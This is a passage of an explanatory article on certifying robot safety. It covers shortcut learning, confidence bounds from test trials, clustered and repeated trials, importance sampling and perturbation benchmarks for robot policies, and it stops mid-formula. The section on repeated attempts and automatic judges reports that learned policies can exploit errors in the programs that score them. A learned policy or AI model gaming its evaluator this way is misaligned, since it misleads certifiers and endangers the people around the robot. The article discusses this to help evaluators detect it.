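# Telling scripted competence from general competence when certifying robots for safety

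## Safety certificates, and the difference between scripted and general competence

In a safety certificate, an independent body vouches that a robot meets stated safety requirements. Makers seek certificates because a contract or the law requires them, or to win customers' trust, and they now do so for robots that move among shoppers and warehouse staff. The certifying body can observe a robot in only a limited number of situations, but people will rely on it in many others. A robot may have behaved well in the test because it behaves safely in general, or because its makers tuned it, knowingly or not, to the test conditions.

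How a reviewer can assess a robot depends on its policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does. If engineers wrote the policy by hand, the reviewer can read its rules. In many recent robots, the policy is a neural network that learned from recorded examples or from practice in a simulator, and nobody can simply read off what it responds to.

### What a certificate covers and who issues it

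The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the standards that robot makers follow. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a product, usually in a laboratory, and certification as an independent body's written assurance that the product meets specific requirements. A robot can therefore be certified only as meeting a list of requirements, not as safe in general.

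ISO does not issue certificates. Standards bodies write requirements, laboratories and certification bodies check products against them, and regulators decide where a check is compulsory and whose checks count. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, recognizes private laboratories to certify products, each for particular standards and testing sites, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Other organizations write the test standards, and OSHA's recognition of a laboratory does not endorse the equipment it certifies. The CE mark on goods in Europe is weaker evidence, since by itself it means only that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU rules. However, the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires third-party assessment for six product categories, including safety components whose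 behavior evolves through machine learning. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

A single certificate can cover some claims that hold in most settings and others that may not. In March, the testing and certification company UL Solutions (2026) announced its first certificate for a robot in public spaces, a shelf-scanning machine called Tally that drives along shop aisles. The certificate covers the robot and its charging dock under one standard for service robots, and the evaluation included fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement. The evidence about movement needs closer reading than the evidence about fire and shock. The risk of a battery fire depends little on which shop the robot is in, but whether the robot avoids a toddler may depend on the aisle, the lighting and how the child moves.

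Companies are tempted to claim more than a safety certificate supports. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the company's humanoid robot, Digit, passed a field evaluation by an OSHA-recognized laboratory at one customer's fulfillment center. The company concedes that such evaluations are "site-specific" but concludes in the same sentence that passing "proves that Digit is ready for real-world applications." An evaluation at one site supports a claim about that site. To extend the claim to other sites, the company would need evidence about how they differ and whether the differences affect the robot.

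### The operating domain

A robot or vehicle's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For vehicles, the technical term is operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives the usual definition of this term as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function." These conditions may include places, times of day, weather and types of road.

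In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must validate their systems through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and keep monitoring them after deployment. An earlier draft, described in the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also requires manufacturers to state the operating domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather and lighting. The draft also draws on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

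In *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins says that a maker who has stated the domain must then show that the vehicle operates safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this last step either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Hawkins also warns that if makers leave an important condition out of the description, it may drop out of the whole assurance process. Published checklists help, but none guarantees completeness. A robot can therefore end up with a certificate broader than its evidence without anyone having cheated, because nobody thought to write down, say, what the people in the test were wearing.

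### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, has described how the habit of mistaking performance for competence makes this difference easy to miss. His example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) is chess programs, which outplay every human. The programs of the time had little of a person's competence at chess, since they could not explain why a type of move is good or teach a pupil except by serving as a sparring partner.

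Brooks (2017) traced the confusion to a social skill that works well on people, judging general ability from a single performance. A stranger who gives sensible directions in the street can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. Someone who recognizes a photograph of people playing Frisbee can say what shape a Frisbee is, whereas the image-labeling software of 2017 could not. Newer systems can, but the inference is still faulty when applied to machines. An observer can reasonably generalize from one human success because of long experience with which human abilities go together, but a robot may have reached the same result in a different way.

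A hypothetical warehouse robot carries bins along the aisles and should stop whenever a person is in its way. Its maker trained and tested it in one building, with one kind of floor, one level of lighting and staff who all wear yellow vests. It stopped for people every time.

Scripted competence is good behavior that depends on features of the test setting that the task does not require, such as a fixed layout, a particular floor or a yellow vest. It may be programmed by an engineer or learned by a network. General competence is good behavior that persists when such features change within a stated range of conditions, and it comes in degrees. The warehouse robot might stop for people in both dim and bright light but still depend on the vest. Its competence would then be general for lighting but scripted for clothing, and a bare statement that it "generalizes" would be useless to a safety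 engineer.

The difference can be put as a number. Engineers call the mix of situations met in testing the test distribution, and the mix met in use the deployment distribution. If F stands for the share of encounters in which the robot fails to stop in time, then

gap = F(deployment) − F(test).

A large gap between a robot's results in the test and elsewhere means that the test overstated the robot's competence. A robot can have no gap and still be unsafe, for example if it hits one person in twenty in both places. The definition of failure also matters, because a robot that freezes at every shadow fails at its task but hurts nobody. Most robot studies count failed tasks, so readers cannot convert their figures into injury rates without knowing how the tasks failed.

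### Three explanations for the same stop

Visitors to a warehouse see a robot roll toward a worker and stop. The robot may be programmed to brake at that spot, with the worker told where to stand. A remote operator may be watching through the camera and pressing the brake. The robot may also be running a learned policy that has memorized its setting and brakes on cues found only in that building. Or the policy may respond to the relevant cue, the presence of a person.

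Different checks expose different kinds of false competence. A choreographed robot fails as soon as the worker steps out at an unplanned moment. A robot whose policy has memorized its setting passes that test, because the familiar cues are all still there, and fails only when someone changes them. Changing the scene does not expose remote operation. A human operator recognizes people in any clothes, so the robot will seem to have more general competence than any policy could give it. To rule out remote operation, testers have to establish who or what is in control, for instance by cutting the radio link.

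A remotely operated robot can earn a safety certificate. In June, UL Solutions (2026) announced its first for such a machine, an inspection robot for explosive atmospheres. The certificate covers the risk of explosion and is no evidence about how the robot would steer without its operator.

### Shortcut learning

The memorizing policy is an example of what machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did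 very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions of the shapes rather than the shapes themselves.

At least three rules fit the original pictures: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures of the same kind could not show which rule was being used. Likewise, more weeks of testing in the same warehouse may improve the statistics, but they cannot distinguish between rules that all fit the conditions there.

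The effect also occurs outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that shortcuts exploiting details of the simulation can partly explain why robot policies often perform worse when moved from a simulator to a real machine.

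*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) gives a formal version for robots. Write u for the factors that matter to the task and v for those that do not. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output depends on v when it should depend on u alone. The opportunity arises when the two are statistically dependent in the training data, that is, when

p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v).

In the warehouse, u is whether a person is in the way and v is whether a yellow vest is in view. If half the training scenes contain a person and every person wears a vest, then person and vest occur together in half the scenes, rather than the quarter expected if they were independent. This dependence makes it possible for the policy to use the vest as a shortcut for detecting a person, but doesn't prove that it did.

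Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule for such cases, adapted from animal psychology: a result should never be attributed to a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain it. This suits certification well as a rule about who carries the burden of proof. It does not mean that networks only ever learn shortcuts, and the researchers explicitly reject that reading.

### Telling a robot that stops for people from one that stops for vests

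The two candidate rules, "stop for people" and "stop for yellow vests," produce the same behavior wherever people and vests appear together. Telling them apart requires scenes that show a person without a vest or a vest without a person.

| Scene | Robot that stops for people | Robot that stops for vests |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | Stops | Stops |
| Empty aisle | Drives on | Drives on |
| Person without a vest | Stops | Drives on and may hit the person |
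| Vest on a hook, nobody there | Drives on | Stops for no reason |

The maker's test contained only the top two scenes. A visitor in a dark coat would create the dangerous mismatch, and a worker whose vest is hidden behind a box might too. A vest on a hook only wastes time in daily use, but testing with one reveals the same dependence on the vest without putting anyone at risk.

A perturbation test changes one feature of a familiar task to see whether the robot's behavior changes as it should. A held-out test is broader. It takes place in conditions that nobody used to build, tune or select the system, such as a second warehouse. The floor and the lighting are also worth changing, each in its own test, but these changes expose other weaknesses. For example, a robot may detect a person in time but still slide into them on a slippery floor. If testers changed the floor, the lighting and people's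 clothes all at once, they could learn that the robot fails but not why.

Cars offer a real counterpart. In the standard pedestrian test of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the dummies wear black shirts and blue pants. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which researchers changed the clothes and drove three 2023 models at an adult dummy at 25 mph, under several levels of road lighting. With modest added lighting and a dummy in white, the Honda CR-V slowed by 95% on average. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' outfits, neither the CR-V nor the Mazda CX-5 slowed at all under any lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped completely in every run except one with the strips, when it slowed by 82%.

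The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier nighttime evaluation, and the Forester had earned "superior." The ratings ranked those two cars correctly, but a buyer could not have learned from them that a road worker's clothes might keep a car from braking. The CR-V also failed to slow for a dummy in black when using low beams on an unlit road. The researchers do not know why the strips caused trouble, and three models in one crossing maneuver are weak evidence about cars in general. Later tests suggest that the problem persists. *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal article on tests by the American motoring organization of that name, reports that the rate at which cars avoided a pedestrian at night rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

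### When scripted competence is enough

Some engineers deliberately build systems that depend on safety vests. *A Customized Vision System for Tracking Humans Wearing Reflective Safety Clothing* (Mosberger, Andreasson and Lilienthal, 2014) describes a camera system for industrial vehicles that detects workers only by the reflectors on their clothing. It takes one image with an infrared flash and one without, finds the areas that are much brighter with the flash, and uses a trained classifier to distinguish safety clothing from other reflectors. This approach is attractive because reflectors stand out in poor light and in any body posture. SEEN Safety's commercial system for forklifts also detects reflective tape, and the company's *Six things to consider* states that everyone must wear standard high-visibility clothing.

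Such a system can be safe if the setting really is fixed. Let q be the share of encounters in deployment in which the person wears no vest, and suppose that nothing else differs from the test. Then

gap = q × (F(no vest) − F(vest)).

If a site admits nobody without a vest, q is zero and the gap disappears, even if the robot can't detect people without vests. But if one person in fifty lacks a vest, and the robot fails in 0.1% of encounters with people wearing vests and 90% of encounters with people who aren't, its overall failure rate is about 1.9%, roughly nineteen times the rate in the test. The site's safety then depends on the person handing out vests at the door, and an accurate certificate would include the vest rule in the operating domain.

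A robot can also be safe outside its domain without being able to work there. In a safe failure, the robot does not complete its task but harms nobody, for example because it stops in time. If the warehouse lights go out, a simple light sensor can halt the robot, which needs no general competence at seeing in the dark. The difficulty lies in the second item on Hawkins's list, detecting that the conditions no longer hold. Darkness is easy to detect, but a robot that finds people by their vests has no such easy way to notice a person without one, since that is the ability it lacks. It needs some independent means, such as a sensor that stops it for any obstacle.

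Narrowing the domain can also make some robots useless for their intended purpose. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that designers of factory robots can usually limit the task, the workspace and the people in it. Homes, however, normally have children, visitors, pets and clutter, and in Lee's view a humanoid that is safe only around healthy adults in standardized rooms is not really a domestic robot. Its maker could still design it to fail safely, but if it stopped whenever conditions differed from those in the tests, it would be stopped for most of the day.

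## What a number of successful trials can prove

The maker of the warehouse robot might support its safety claim by reporting that a person stepped into the robot's path 300 times and the robot stopped in time every time. A robot that never fails would produce this record, but a robot that fails once in a thousand encounters would also produce it about 74% of the time. We can use the record to calculate an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. The limit holds only if the trials are a random sample of the encounters the robot will meet in use, and if they are independent, meaning that the result of one trial does not change the odds in another.

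### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in any one trial. It succeeds once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the maker must have been to see no failures. Engineers commonly stop accepting luck as an explanation when its probability falls below 5%, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the record solves

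(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives bounds of 5.8% after 50 clean trials and 13.9% after 20.

The usual name for this result is a 95% confidence bound. It means that a robot with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, though the name is easy to misread that way. A certifier who wants 99% confidence replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and needs about 460 trials without a failure to support the same 1% bound.

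Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies in simulation, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is an exact calculation for any number of failures. The simpler approximations in many textbooks are unreliable when failures are rare. The most common one gives a margin of error of zero when there are no failures, so 20 successes in 20 trials would imply that the robot never fails.

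Testers also have to record whether each failure was a missed person or a needless stop. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied the same problem in a car's safety monitor, which can overlook a danger or brake needlessly. They found that when the logs don't distinguish between these failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

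### Rare harms and the RAND mileage

Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a rare harm takes a very large number of trials. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organization RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are more frequent, 3.9 million miles without one would support a claim to match the human rate.

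The 275 million miles would be enough only if the cars caused no deaths and the company claimed merely to match human drivers. If the cars were really 20% safer, the company would need about 5 billion miles to show it, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

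Later writers have disputed parts of the arithmetic more than the conclusion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies calculated their multi-billion-mile figures with the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million, which RAND derived without a bell curve. It is also a weak objection to the 5 billion, because the cars would cause about 43 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation usable when more than 30 are expected. The criticism is fair, however, when they apply the same formula to much larger improvements. For a car twice as safe as human drivers, the calculation is based on fewer than three expected deaths.

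In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini in defense of RAND's conclusion. Strigini considers the conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and notes that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor how people use it changes. In practice, companies update their software and move into new cities.

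The robotaxi company Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By RAND's figures, detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers in injuries takes 161 million miles, so Waymo has driven enough for that, but far less than it would need for deaths. Waymo also gathered these miles by carrying passengers, so they can inform a decision to expand the service but were not available when it began.

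An assessor who also uses other evidence can require fewer miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a method called conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The assessor first states a limited belief based on design reviews and earlier checks, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least ten times safer than the human average. The assessor then adopts the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with that statement, which in this example are that the car is either exactly ten times safer or just slightly worse than the human average. About 76 million miles without a death are then enough for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than average. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the requirement is about 300 million miles, more than RAND's. The reduction depends entirely on the evidence for the 90% confidence, so that evidence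 needs as much scrutiny as the driving record.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, show one way to build such prior confidence. They break a crash down into steps: a hazard appears, the car's perception system misses it or reacts late, and the hazard does not resolve itself. Each step happens often enough to measure separately, and a model combines the measurements into a crash rate. The result depends on whether the model has left out a route to a crash. Salako and Muhammad describe another approach, which is to put the cars on the road in stages. A small fleet limits the early risk, and each stretch of safe driving justifies somewhat more exposure.

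For ordinary software, mathematical analysis can replace part of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion runs, which would take three billion clean runs to establish by the 3/n rule. If analysis of the code determines what happens in 99% of cases, weighted by how often they occur, testers need only 30 million runs sampled from the remaining 1%. Learned policies that act on camera images are much harder to analyze this way.

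### The bound covers only the conditions sampled

An operating domain lists the conditions in which a robot may work, but not how often each occurs. Software engineers call a list that includes these frequencies an operational profile. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that a failure rate has a definite meaning only relative to such a profile. Ordinary test driving samples the profile automatically, as long as the company drives where and when its customers will.

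The warehouse maker did not sample it. Everyone in its trials wore a yellow vest, so 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at 1% for people in vests and put no limit at all on the rate for anyone else. If a share q of the people in deployment wear no vest, a cautious reviewer has to allow for the possibility that the robot fails with every one of them:

F(deployment) ≤ (1 − q) × 3/n + q.

If one person in fifty lacks a vest, the bound is about 3% instead of 1%. A million more trials with vests would lower it only to 2%.

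The same restriction applies to formal guarantees from simulators. In *CORE-RL*, the computer resets the simulation to a fresh random state before each episode, which makes the trials independent by design. The guarantee covers only the random disturbances the engineers programmed and the policy they tested, running as it ran in the test. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often the robot updates its commands, or how much of the recent past it takes into account, is enough to make it a different system for evaluation.

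### Trials in the same building

Suppose that the maker ran its 300 trials in three warehouses, 100 in each. Trials in one building share a floor, lighting and shelving, so they tend to turn out alike. Statisticians measure this likeness by the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if trials in the same building resemble each other no more than trials in different buildings, and 1 if all trials in a building have the same result. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who share a doctor's practice. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for groups of m members:

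design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation.

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect in the warehouses is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 300 trials carry as much information as 300 / 50.5, or about 6, independent ones. Six trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 40%. The conversion is rough, because the design effect describes the precision of an average and not the length of a run without failures, but it shows that trials in only three buildings are weak evidence of a low failure rate.

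| Warehouses | Trials in each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5.9 | 40% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.0 | 39% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many trials in the same three warehouses adds almost nothing. The equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed the number of warehouses divided by the correlation between trials within a warehouse, which gives a limit of six here. If the correlation were 1, the limit would be three. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that there is no advantage in measuring more than one member of a group whose members are all identical. A test report therefore has to state the number of sites as well as the number of runs.

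Besides buildings, *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, the same human operators and continuous operation as sources of similarity between trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, the robot does one job after another without anyone tidying up in between, so a mistake in one job can spoil the next. The paper recommends treating each whole run as one unit of evidence or correcting for the dependence between jobs, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

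If all 300 of a maker's trials succeed, the results contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The figure of 0.5 would have to come from another source, such as tests of similar robots, or from a finer measure than success or failure, like the distance at which the robot stopped. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor who doubts independence should sometimes be less confident after a clean record than after one with some failures. A long series of successes may come from a reliable system, or from an unreliable one that happened to stay in easy conditions. A few isolated failures can be evidence against the second explanation.

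### Repeated attempts

A robot that fails 10% of the time passes a test requiring 20 successes in 20 trials with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If its maker can submit the robot ten times without improving it, with new trials each time, the robot passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^10, or about 0.73.

Repeated attempts also lower the confidence level. A robot that fails 13.9% of the time, the bound for 20 clean trials, has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. A certifier who allows ten attempts can restore 95% confidence by requiring 36 clean trials instead of 20, which cuts the chance of passing each attempt by luck to about a tenth. That is a modest increase, but the certifier can only set it correctly if the maker discloses every attempt. Demonstration videos rarely come with a count of attempts. A company that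 keeps filming the robot with the 10% failure rate will get 20 clean runs in a row after about 72 runs on average.

Testers create the same problem within a single test if they check the results after each trial and stop when they like what they see. Sequential tests solve it by building the repeated checks into the calculation from the start. They matter because robot trials are slow, and telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, according to the survey *Physical AI*. The survey also describes a sequential method that saves up to 32% of the trials when comparing two policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison from simple success or failure to finer measures of performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with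 many simulated ones. These methods mostly measure how well robots perform tasks, not whether they are safe near people.

Repeated attempts at the same 20 scenes are weaker evidence than attempts at new ones, because the maker can adjust the robot to those scenes between attempts. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with holdout sets, the examples they set aside for a final check. In *The reusable holdout*, published in 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst searching for patterns in pure noise. The analyst kept whichever features seemed to work in both the training data and the holdout set. The resulting classifier scored well above 50% on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than a coin toss on new data.

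Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described a deliberate version in *The Ladder*, also from 2015. A contestant in a machine-learning competition submits random answers, keeps the submissions that happen to score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. This raises the contestant's score on the public leaderboard without requiring any knowledge of the task. A robot maker can do something similar unintentionally by repairing whatever failed in the last attempt. After enough rounds, the robot may have acquired scripted competence suited to those 20 scenes, their layout and their lighting.

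The most direct remedy is to draw fresh scenes from the same operating domain for every attempt. If that costs too much, the certifier can limit the number of attempts and the detail of the feedback. Suppose the certifier drew the scenes at random, keeps them secret, reports only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. A maker who comes back for a tenth attempt has then learned only that the first nine failed, so the correction to 36 trials still holds. If the certifier instead reports the result of each of the 20 trials, the report can take 2^20, or about a million, forms, and the maker can tune the robot differently in response to each. Blum and Hardt propose a compromise in which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin.

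Automatic judges, like test scenes, can become less informative once a robot has trained on them. Many developers now use a program to decide whether a robot succeeded, both in training and in evaluation. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found that the cheap, fast ones tend to be less trustworthy, partly because policies can learn to exploit their errors. If the same program judged both the training and the safety test, a high score may show only that the robot has learned to satisfy the program. A certifier can guard against this by having people or an independent sensor check a sample of the verdicts.

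### Testing rare dangers more often

Suppose that in one warehouse encounter in a thousand, a person steps out from behind a shelf right in front of the robot. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would contain about one such case. Importance sampling lets testers stage the dangerous case far more often and then correct for having done so. If d(x) is the probability of situation x in deployment and t(x) its probability in the test, then

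estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of d(x)/t(x) over all failed trials.

The testers might make half of 1,000 trials step-outs. Each failure in a step-out then counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If the robot fails in 25 of the 500 step-outs and in none of the 500 ordinary encounters, the estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 5 failures in 100,000 encounters. The testers also learn that the robot fails in 5% of step-outs, which they could hardly have learned from a random sample of the same size.

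The estimate is only as accurate as the frequencies used to calculate it. If people actually step out once in a hundred encounters, the true rate is ten times higher, and the trials would not reveal the error. Engineers testing cars often take these frequencies from models of large amounts of human driving, according to Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*. Makers of warehouse or household robots seldom have comparable records. The estimates can also vary from one test to the next. When Capito and colleagues repeated one published method 100 times on the same simulated car, they got 100 different figures.

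Importance sampling is also poor at detecting dangers that nobody has thought of. In the warehouse example, the 500 ordinary encounters without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, more than a hundred times the estimate. The low estimate is convincing only if the testers have other reasons to believe that ordinary encounters are safe.

Testers who only want to find faults can ignore how often each situation occurs in normal use, but staging dangerous situations is still not always the better choice. Zhao and colleagues compare dividing a fixed number of tests equally among types of situation with drawing the same number at random from normal use. Equal division is more likely to expose a fault in a rare type of situation, while random testing finds a fault in a common type sooner, and repairing that fault prevents more failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study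 of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A robot maker could repair many such faults and leave the risk to warehouse staff almost unchanged.

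## Experiments that change one feature of a familiar task

A perturbation test compares a robot's behavior in two scenes that differ in one feature. If the task depends on that feature, the robot should change its behavior correctly; otherwise, it should behave the same way in both scenes. In the warehouse, the robot should still stop for a worker who has taken off their vest, but it should drive on if the worker is removed from the scene.

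With u again standing for what matters to the task and v for what does not, a policy should meet two conditions:

policy(u, v) = policy(u, v′) for any change in v, and

policy(u, v) ≠ policy(u′, v) whenever the change in u calls for a different action.

A robot can meet either condition and fail the other. One that never moves, for example, passes every test of changes that should not matter, because its behavior never changes. The robot that stops for vests fails both conditions, because it responds to the vest rather than the person.

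An average score can hide these failures. The four warehouse scenes cover every combination of person or no person and vest or no vest. The robot that stops for vests and the robot that never moves each get two scenes right, so both would score 50%. A stricter score gives credit only to a robot that gets all four right, so both would score zero.

Researchers have run many of these tests on robot arms in simulators, where they can restore a scene exactly and change one thing. The arms run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

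### A benchmark that reused its training tasks

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It has four suites of ten tasks each, and developers usually run 50 trials per task. Most vision-language-action models succeed in more than 95% of trials. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. An arm that replayed memorized movements could therefore score almost as well as one that looked for the bottle.

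Zhou and colleagues tested three models on versions of the tasks with different object colors and sizes, positions, wording, goals or backgrounds. Some changes, mainly moving objects or changing the goal, reduced success rates from above 90% to 0%. For OpenVLA and π0, success dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. For the newer π0.5, this happened at about 0.4 units. When objects moved in one suite, called Goal, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models never succeeded.

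Individual runs suggest that the arms were responding to where the salad dressing usually stood rather than to the object itself or the instruction. The researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm reached for its usual spot and grasped the air. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd," the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

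These runs are illustrations, so they do not establish how often such failures happen. The nonsense instruction shows only that the arm did not need the words in that scene, not whether it would obey a different instruction that made sense.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while varying seven features of the LIBERO tasks one at a time. Two of the models had these success rates:

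| Feature changed | Examples | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original tasks | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera | Distance, position, angle | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | Color, direction, shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | Wall and table textures | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | Blur, jitter | 79.4% | 76.7% |
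| Object layout | Extra objects, moved target | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance the most. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but some double the camera's distance from the table, so a policy that fails under those is not necessarily fragile.

Changing one feature at a time also helped to explain the scores. Several models coped well with new lighting, and the researchers suspected that a second camera on the arm's wrist was the reason. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. Object layout combined an easy change with a hard one. Five of the models' success rates fell only slightly when extra objects appeared on the table, but far more when the target moved.

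OpenVLA-OFT passed a test of reworded instructions largely because it was not using the words. Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success rates by about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 16. A model could do well on this test either by understanding language or by ignoring it. To find out which, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the Object suite. They then changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce," with both items on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the arms tended to carry out the original task.

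### The same starting state under different instructions

An arm that fetches soup when told to fetch tomato sauce may be ignoring the instruction, unable to grasp the sauce, or failing because the scene looks unfamiliar. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment that separates these explanations. They took twelve policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, and built 48 new scenes from familiar objects and skills. They released no demonstrations of the new scenes.

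The best policy had an average success rate of about 40%, but the rate varied widely between scenes for a reason unrelated to difficulty. In one scene, the instruction was to pick up the smaller block, and 77% of runs succeeded because the policies tended to pick up that block whatever the instruction. Only 1.2% of runs succeeded in a scene where the instruction was to pick up the block on the plate, which was not the policies' usual choice.

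The central test used ten scenes in which the robot has to pick one of several objects. The researchers fixed a starting state, including every object's position, the robot's pose and the simulator's random seed. If the scene had k candidate objects, they replayed that state k times, each time with an instruction that asked for a different object. They counted the first object that the robot moved by at least 5 cm as its choice, so a robot that chose correctly and then dropped the object still got credit for choosing. A starting state counted as a success only if the choice was right under all k instructions:

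share of states followed = (1/S) × the sum over all S states of c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ,

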